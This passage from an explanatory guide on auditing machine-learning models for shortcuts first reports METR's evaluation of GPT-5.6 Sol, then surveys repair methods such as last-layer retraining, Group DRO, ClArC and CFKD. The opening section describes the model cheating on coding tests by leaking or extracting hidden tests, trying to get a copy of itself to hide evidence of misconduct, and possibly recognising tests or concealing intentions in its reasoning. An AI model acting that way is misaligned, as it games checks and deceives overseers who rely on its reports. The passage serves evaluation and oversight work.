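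Finding no rise would be less informative, because the direction might represent only words that are common in artificial prompts, as with many of the supposed reasoning features, and the model could still recognise the test in another way. The experiment also requires more access than outside evaluators often have. METR, for example, used GPT-5.6 Sol through an interface that accepts prompts and returns text. It writes that a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot establish whether models are merely learning to evade monitoring, because doing so requires deep access to a developer's internal systems.

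### A time horizon of 11 hours or 270

METR's main measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol, the 50% time horizon, shows how much a score's meaning can depend on how the model succeeded. It is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the model attempted over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

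METR detected more cheating in one model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. It defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

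| How METR counts detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (the run is discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model solves three of ten long tasks honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% (three out of six) if the auditor discards the four runs. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%, so these ten tasks could be above the horizon, below it or exactly on it, depending on how the auditor treats cheating.

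Each figure measures something different. A company that wants honest work from the model should count cheating as failure. This may underestimate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had not found a way around them. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model can satisfy the checks by any means, which could be useful to someone who has to secure those checks. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several informative long tasks.

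METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of what the model can do. Even the lowest depends on how well METR detects cheating, because an undetected case counts as success. METR also says that the wording of prompts and instructions can influence how often a model cheats. It instead used other test results from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model's abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had to approve the publication, and METR states that the review did not change its conclusions.

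An auditor who evaluates actions therefore needs the full record of each run, like the recordings that revealed the Pinball agent's nudging.

### Stated reasoning as an explanation

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, is much easier to read than a list of internal features. If a model writes that it will look for the hidden tests instead of solving the task, an auditor has good reason to inspect what it did next.

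On current evidence, a model's stated reasoning cannot replace the other checks. A chain of thought is an output of the model, and it may leave out whatever determined the answer. Training can make this worse. METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the chain of thought, because penalising what a model writes there would pressure it to conceal its intentions. The incidents that OpenAI shared with METR include attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misconduct.

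METR nevertheless finds it reassuring that the misconduct was so open, and argues that OpenAI would probably also have detected more dangerous tendencies. But a method that detects obvious problems may miss subtle ones, just as relevance maps revealed a hospital tag but not a blur. METR acknowledges this risk and says it could become more concerned if future models showed much less misconduct, since they might have learned to hide it.

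An auditor can measure how often a model's stated reasoning omits a known cue. In a hypothetical test, the auditor adds the remark "a professor prefers answer B" to 200 questions that the model had not answered with B. The model then chooses B for 60 of them, compared with 10 when the auditor asks the questions again without the remark. The remark therefore accounts for about 50 of the changed answers. If the reasoning mentions the professor in only 15 of the 60 cases, then the remark changed at least 35 answers without being mentioned in the reasoning.

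## Repairing, restricting or rejecting the model

Once an experiment has confirmed that a model relies on a shortcut, the options are to collect other data, repair the model, limit its use or reject it. The choice depends on where the shortcut came from, how much harm it can do and whether there are enough data to check a repair.

### Choosing among the four options

Collecting different data works best if the shortcut arose from the way developers gathered their examples. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* calls such correlations sampling-induced. If one clinic tags only its malignant lesions, adding photographs from clinics that tag nothing will weaken the correlation between tags and malignancy. A larger sample of birds would not weaken the link between waterbirds and water, so the developers would have to deliberately look for landbirds on water. Sometimes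 the necessary data hardly exist, as with pneumonia patients who had asthma but received no intensive care.

Anders and colleagues object to deleting the affected examples and retraining, because this discards the useful content of those examples and retraining a large model can be very expensive. In the invented watermark example, deleting every watermarked image would leave 98 images of class A and only 2 of class B.

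Repairing a model makes sense if it has learned the legitimate features as well as the shortcut, or if training a new one would cost too much. Most repairs need some examples in which the shortcut and the label disagree, and checking the repair requires additional examples of this kind.

Limiting a model's use is reasonable if the model is sound for a clearly definable purpose or set of inputs. The unrepaired pneumonia model, for example, could forecast deaths for an insurer but not advise on admission. Someone must also be able to enforce the limit. Software could detect clinic tags in photographs and send those photographs to a dermatologist, but it could hardly filter out a hospital's general image style, which is recognisable in most regions of an X-ray.

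Rejection is the safest choice if mistakes would be serious and nobody can get the data needed to verify a repair. It is also easier to justify if there is a good alternative, such as the simpler model that the pneumonia researchers chose over their neural networks.

### Penalising attributions on forbidden features

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add a penalty to the training loss for sensitivity to forbidden features. An annotator fills in a table A, in which A_nd is 1 if feature d should not matter for example n, and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

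−Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²,

where yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, ŷₙₖ is the predicted probability of class k, and the θᵢ are the model's parameters. The λ₁ term is the new one, and it grows when a small change in a forbidden feature would change the predicted probabilities. The other two terms reward correct answers and discourage large parameters, as in ordinary training.

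In one test, every image of a handwritten digit had a grey square in a random corner. The square's shade revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Without the penalty, the network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images. With the penalty and the squares marked as forbidden, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same level the network reached on ordinary digits.

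Developers can't choose λ₁ by the usual validation score, because a model that uses the squares would score higher on validation images that also contain them. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing λ₁ until the penalty is about as large as the term for correct answers.

Penalising a model for using one rule can also make it switch to another. In a set of small artificial images, two rules each determined the class: whether the four corner pixels had the same colour, and whether three pixels in the top row all had different colours. The network always learned the corner rule until the researchers penalised it for relying on the corners, and then it learned the top-row rule. The switch required about 1,000 annotated images (5% of the dataset), or only 50 if every training batch included annotated ones. Both rules were valid in this dataset, but in real data the replacement could be another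 shortcut.

### Removing a concept direction

Marking pixels doesn't help with a colour cast, which covers the whole image. Anders and colleagues instead remove the shortcut's concept vector from the activations of one layer. If v is that vector, scaled to length 1, and z is the average activation of examples without the shortcut, their method P-ClArC replaces each activation a with

a′ = a − v (v · (a − z)).

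Every image then has the same value in the direction v as the average clean image. Suppose again that a layer has one channel for the lesion and one for the tag, and that the score is lesion + 3 × tag. With v = (0, 1) and z = (1, 0), a tagged image with activations (1, 1) becomes (1, 0), and its score falls from 4 to 1.

The projection also changes images without the shortcut, which does harm if the vector v is inaccurate. If the tagged examples also had larger lesions, v might point in the direction (2, 1). An untagged image with a large lesion, (3, 0), would then become (1.4, −0.8), and its score would fall from 3 to −1. The repaired model could miss a cancer that the original detected.

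A related method, A-ClArC, adds the shortcut's direction, v, to the activations of every image and continues training, so the shortcut no longer distinguishes the classes. RR-ClArC leaves the activations unchanged and penalizes the model's squared sensitivity to the concept, (∇ₐf · v)². This applies Ross and colleagues' idea to a concept instead of individual pixels.

### Retraining on balanced groups

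An image classifier can rely on the background even though it has learned to recognise the bird in the picture. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on images in which bird and background matched 95% of the time. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% when a plain grey background replaced the scenery. When bird and background always matched in training, the figures were 38.4% and 94%.

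The repair therefore keeps the network's earlier layers and retrains only the last one, on a small dataset with the same number of images from each group. Kirichenko and colleagues report that this works significantly better with images held out from the original training. Retraining the last layer can't recover features that the earlier layers have discarded. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) note in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that this sometimes happens to important features, and they improved worst-group accuracy by selecting features from all layers.

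Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on photographs of skin lesions. Coloured patches appeared on the skin in nearly half of the benign training images but in none of the malignant ones. The researchers pasted patches onto malignant images to create the missing group for retraining and testing.

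| Group | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The repaired model finds many more cancers but raises more false alarms on benign lesions without a patch. Some of this change may come from the class balance rather than the patches, because malignant images made up half of the balanced data but only 12% of the training data. The last row is also suspicious, because the repaired model did much better on malignant images with pasted patches than on those without, while the patches made almost no difference to the original model's accuracy. The repaired model may have learned to recognise pasted patches, which would be a new shortcut. Le and colleagues did not test this, but they found that some of the units the repaired model still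 used switched from the lesion to the patch whenever a patch was present.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) changes what training minimises. Instead of the average loss, it minimises the loss of the worst group,

min_θ max_g L_g(θ),

where L_g is the average loss in group g. The usual algorithm updates the model on all groups at every step but gives more weight to those with high losses so far. It needs a group label for every training and validation image. Because a large network can simply memorise the few minority images, Delzer and Bender explain, the method also needs strong regularisation, which limits how closely the network can fit individual examples.

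### Retraining on relabelled counterfactuals

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) uses an expert to correct the training data. A generative network produces a counterfactual of each image, which is a version altered to change the model's prediction. The expert then decides whether the correct label has changed too. For example, the prediction may switch from "not smiling" to "smiling". If the person in the altered image now smiles, the model responded to the right feature, and the developers discard the altered image. If only a watermark has become bolder, the expert labels the altered image "not smiling" and the developers add it to the training data.

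These additions mostly fill the rare groups, so the shortcut predicts the label less well. The method needs no group labels and can work even if a group is empty. However, the generator must produce realistic images, and the expert must be able to judge them.

### Five repairs on small datasets

Delzer and Bender compared last-layer retraining, Group DRO, P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD on five image datasets:

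- Squares: the brightness of a small square, with the brightness of the background as the shortcut
- Smiling: whether a person is smiling, with the opacity of a watermark as the shortcut
- Blond: whether a person has blond hair, with gender as the shortcut
- Camelyon17: whether tissue contains breast cancer metastases, with the hospital's colour cast as the shortcut
- Follicles: the maturity of ovarian follicles, with their size as the shortcut

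The researchers built two versions of each of the first four datasets, with 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, the shortcut matches the class in 98% of images, which leaves two minority groups. In the asymmetric version, the shortcut appears in half the images of one class and few of the other, which leaves one minority group. Each minority group has 8 training images and 2 validation images. Follicles is a real dataset of 1,507 images, which the researchers did not rebalance.

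The uncorrected models mostly had good validation scores but did badly on the worst group.

| Dataset | Validation accuracy | Worst group in validation |
|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 97.5% | 0% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 92.0% | 0% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 94.0% | 0% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 77.5% | 0% |
| Blond, symmetric | 92.0% | 50% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 89.0% | 50% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 99.0% | 0% |
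| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 88.5% | 50% |
| Follicles | 89.3% | 54.2% |

The paper prints 0.5% for asymmetric Camelyon17, but this must be a slip for 50%, since the minority group has only two images.

The next table gives results on separate test images for repairs that used the true group labels. Each cell shows mean group accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in per cent.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Last layer | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
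|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
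| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
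| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |
| **Average** | 64.7 / 22.3 | 68.8 / 35.8 | 71.3 / 48.4 | 75.2 / 47.9 | 78.9 / 60.5 | 84.1 / 63.4 |

Delzer and Bender conclude that CFKD was the most consistent repair. It had the best mean group accuracy in six of the nine cases and the second-best in two. Its lead over RR-ClArC was much smaller in worst-group accuracy, which averaged 63.4% against 60.5%. On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD left the mean unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy. The researchers could not determine why, because they lacked the expertise to judge the altered tissue images. No repair brought worst-group accuracy to 90% on any dataset, so a hospital that required 90% would have to reject all of these models.

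The ranking warrants caution. Both researchers have published on CFKD, and Bender co-wrote the paper that introduced it. A network trained on balanced data replaced the human expert, so CFKD benefited from data that the other repairs could not use. The researchers generated four altered images for each original, and a human expert would have had to judge about 4,000 of them per constructed dataset. They also trained only one original model per dataset, so the table doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

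Last-layer retraining was at a particular disadvantage because it had no held-out data. Delzer and Bender wanted every repair to start from the same model and the same images, so they retrained the layer on 32 of the original training images, 8 from each group. Most of the models already classified these images perfectly, which left almost no error to learn from. On Follicles, which had 93 images available per group, last-layer retraining raised mean group accuracy by about ten points.

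### When the group labels come from a search

Developers rarely have group labels, so Delzer and Bender repeated the experiment with labels from spectral relevance analysis, which groups similar relevance maps. They obtained usable labels in only five of the nine cases. CFKD needs no group labels, so its results did not change.

| Dataset | Last layer | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
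| Squares, symmetric | 52.1 / 5.0 | 64.2 / 49.0 | 76.1 / 39.7 | 86.8 / 75.2 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.8 / 45.2 | 76.8 / 56.0 | 76.2 / 32.2 | 90.4 / 73.8 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 54.0 / 18.8 | 59.6 / 40.8 | 64.6 / 34.6 | 57.0 / 12.6 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 77.5 / 57.5 | 77.0 / 38.6 | 76.5 / 32.2 | 75.8 / 34.7 |
| Follicles | 76.1 / 66.7 | 73.5 / 59.3 | 78.3 / 66.7 | 68.8 / 45.8 |

The labels were almost perfect for Squares but much worse elsewhere. For Smiling, the search assigned 30 images to one minority group, and only 20% of them had the right label. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers drew the clusters by hand.

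With these labels, RR-ClArC made the Follicles model worse than it was without repair. On symmetric Squares, however, it did better than with the true labels, although the two sets were nearly identical. Chance in choosing the final model is a likely explanation, because the researchers tried many settings and kept those with the best mean group accuracy in validation.

Two images per group are too few to choose a model reliably, as in the watermark example, and trying many models increases the risk of a poor choice. Suppose a repaired model gets half of all minority images right. In a symmetric dataset, it has a 1 in 16 chance of classifying all four minority validation images correctly. If a developer tries 20 such models and their results are independent, there is a 72% chance that at least one classifies all four correctly. In the study, one of the 20 RR-ClArC candidates for Smiling that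 scored best in validation would have done about as well on the test images as the model repaired with true labels, but selection using the mislabelled validation images led to a much weaker one.

### Judging a repair

The final evaluation of a repair needs data that was not used to make the repair or choose its settings. The auditor should compare the model's accuracy on every group before and after the repair, because a repair can help one group and harm another, as happened with the benign lesions.

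The auditor should also repeat the intervention test that confirmed the flaw, using the same inputs for the original and the repaired model. If adding a tag used to switch 88% of pictures to "horse" and now switches 10%, the same share as adding a neutral patch, the repair has probably worked for that tag. The test should include fainter tags and tags in other corners, because the repair may have affected only the form of the cue that was in the training data.

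A clean relevance map can't replace this test, especially after a repair that penalised attributions. Suppose a tag adds nothing to the score if its strength is below 0.4 and adds 3 if its strength is above 0.6. The training images all have a tag strength of 0 or 1, where the score is flat, so the gradient and the penalty are both zero. A gradient map would show no reliance on the tag, yet adding a tag would still raise the score by 3. Integrated gradients with an untagged reference would reveal the problem here, but they can miss others. Anders and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers manipulated a model's attribution maps without changing its predictions, and conclude that adding a penalty to the loss does not guarantee a change in how the model uses its inputs.

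Finally, the auditor should search the repaired model for substitute shortcuts, starting from the whole dataset rather than the known cue. Delzer and Bender found two unplanned cues, a black bar across some tissue images and the background colour in the Blond portraits. A model that can no longer use the hospital's colour cast might start using the black bar instead. Ross and colleagues suggest training a series of models, each with a penalty on the features that earlier ones relied on most, and having an expert inspect the different rules the models learn. With the handwritten digits, one round was enough to restore normal accuracy, but in the last round the network started using the grey squares again in some cases.

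### What an audit record should contain

Another auditor should be able to repeat the work and question the decision without asking the people who made it. The record should therefore contain:

- the exact version of the model, its intended use, and the list of permitted and forbidden features, with the date on which the auditor wrote it
- the settings of every explanation method, including references, rules, layers and random seeds
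- every search, including those that found nothing, with the number of maps inspected and the names of the people who interpreted the clusters
- the altered inputs from each intervention test, or the code that produces them, with the control edits and all individual predictions
- the number of examples behind every group accuracy, the source of the group labels and an estimate of their error rate
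- the data used for a repair, all the settings tried, the rule for choosing among them, and the results before and after
- the final decision and its reasons, any shortcuts that remain, the limits on use, and the events that should trigger a new audit
- any interest that the auditors have in the model or in the methods they used
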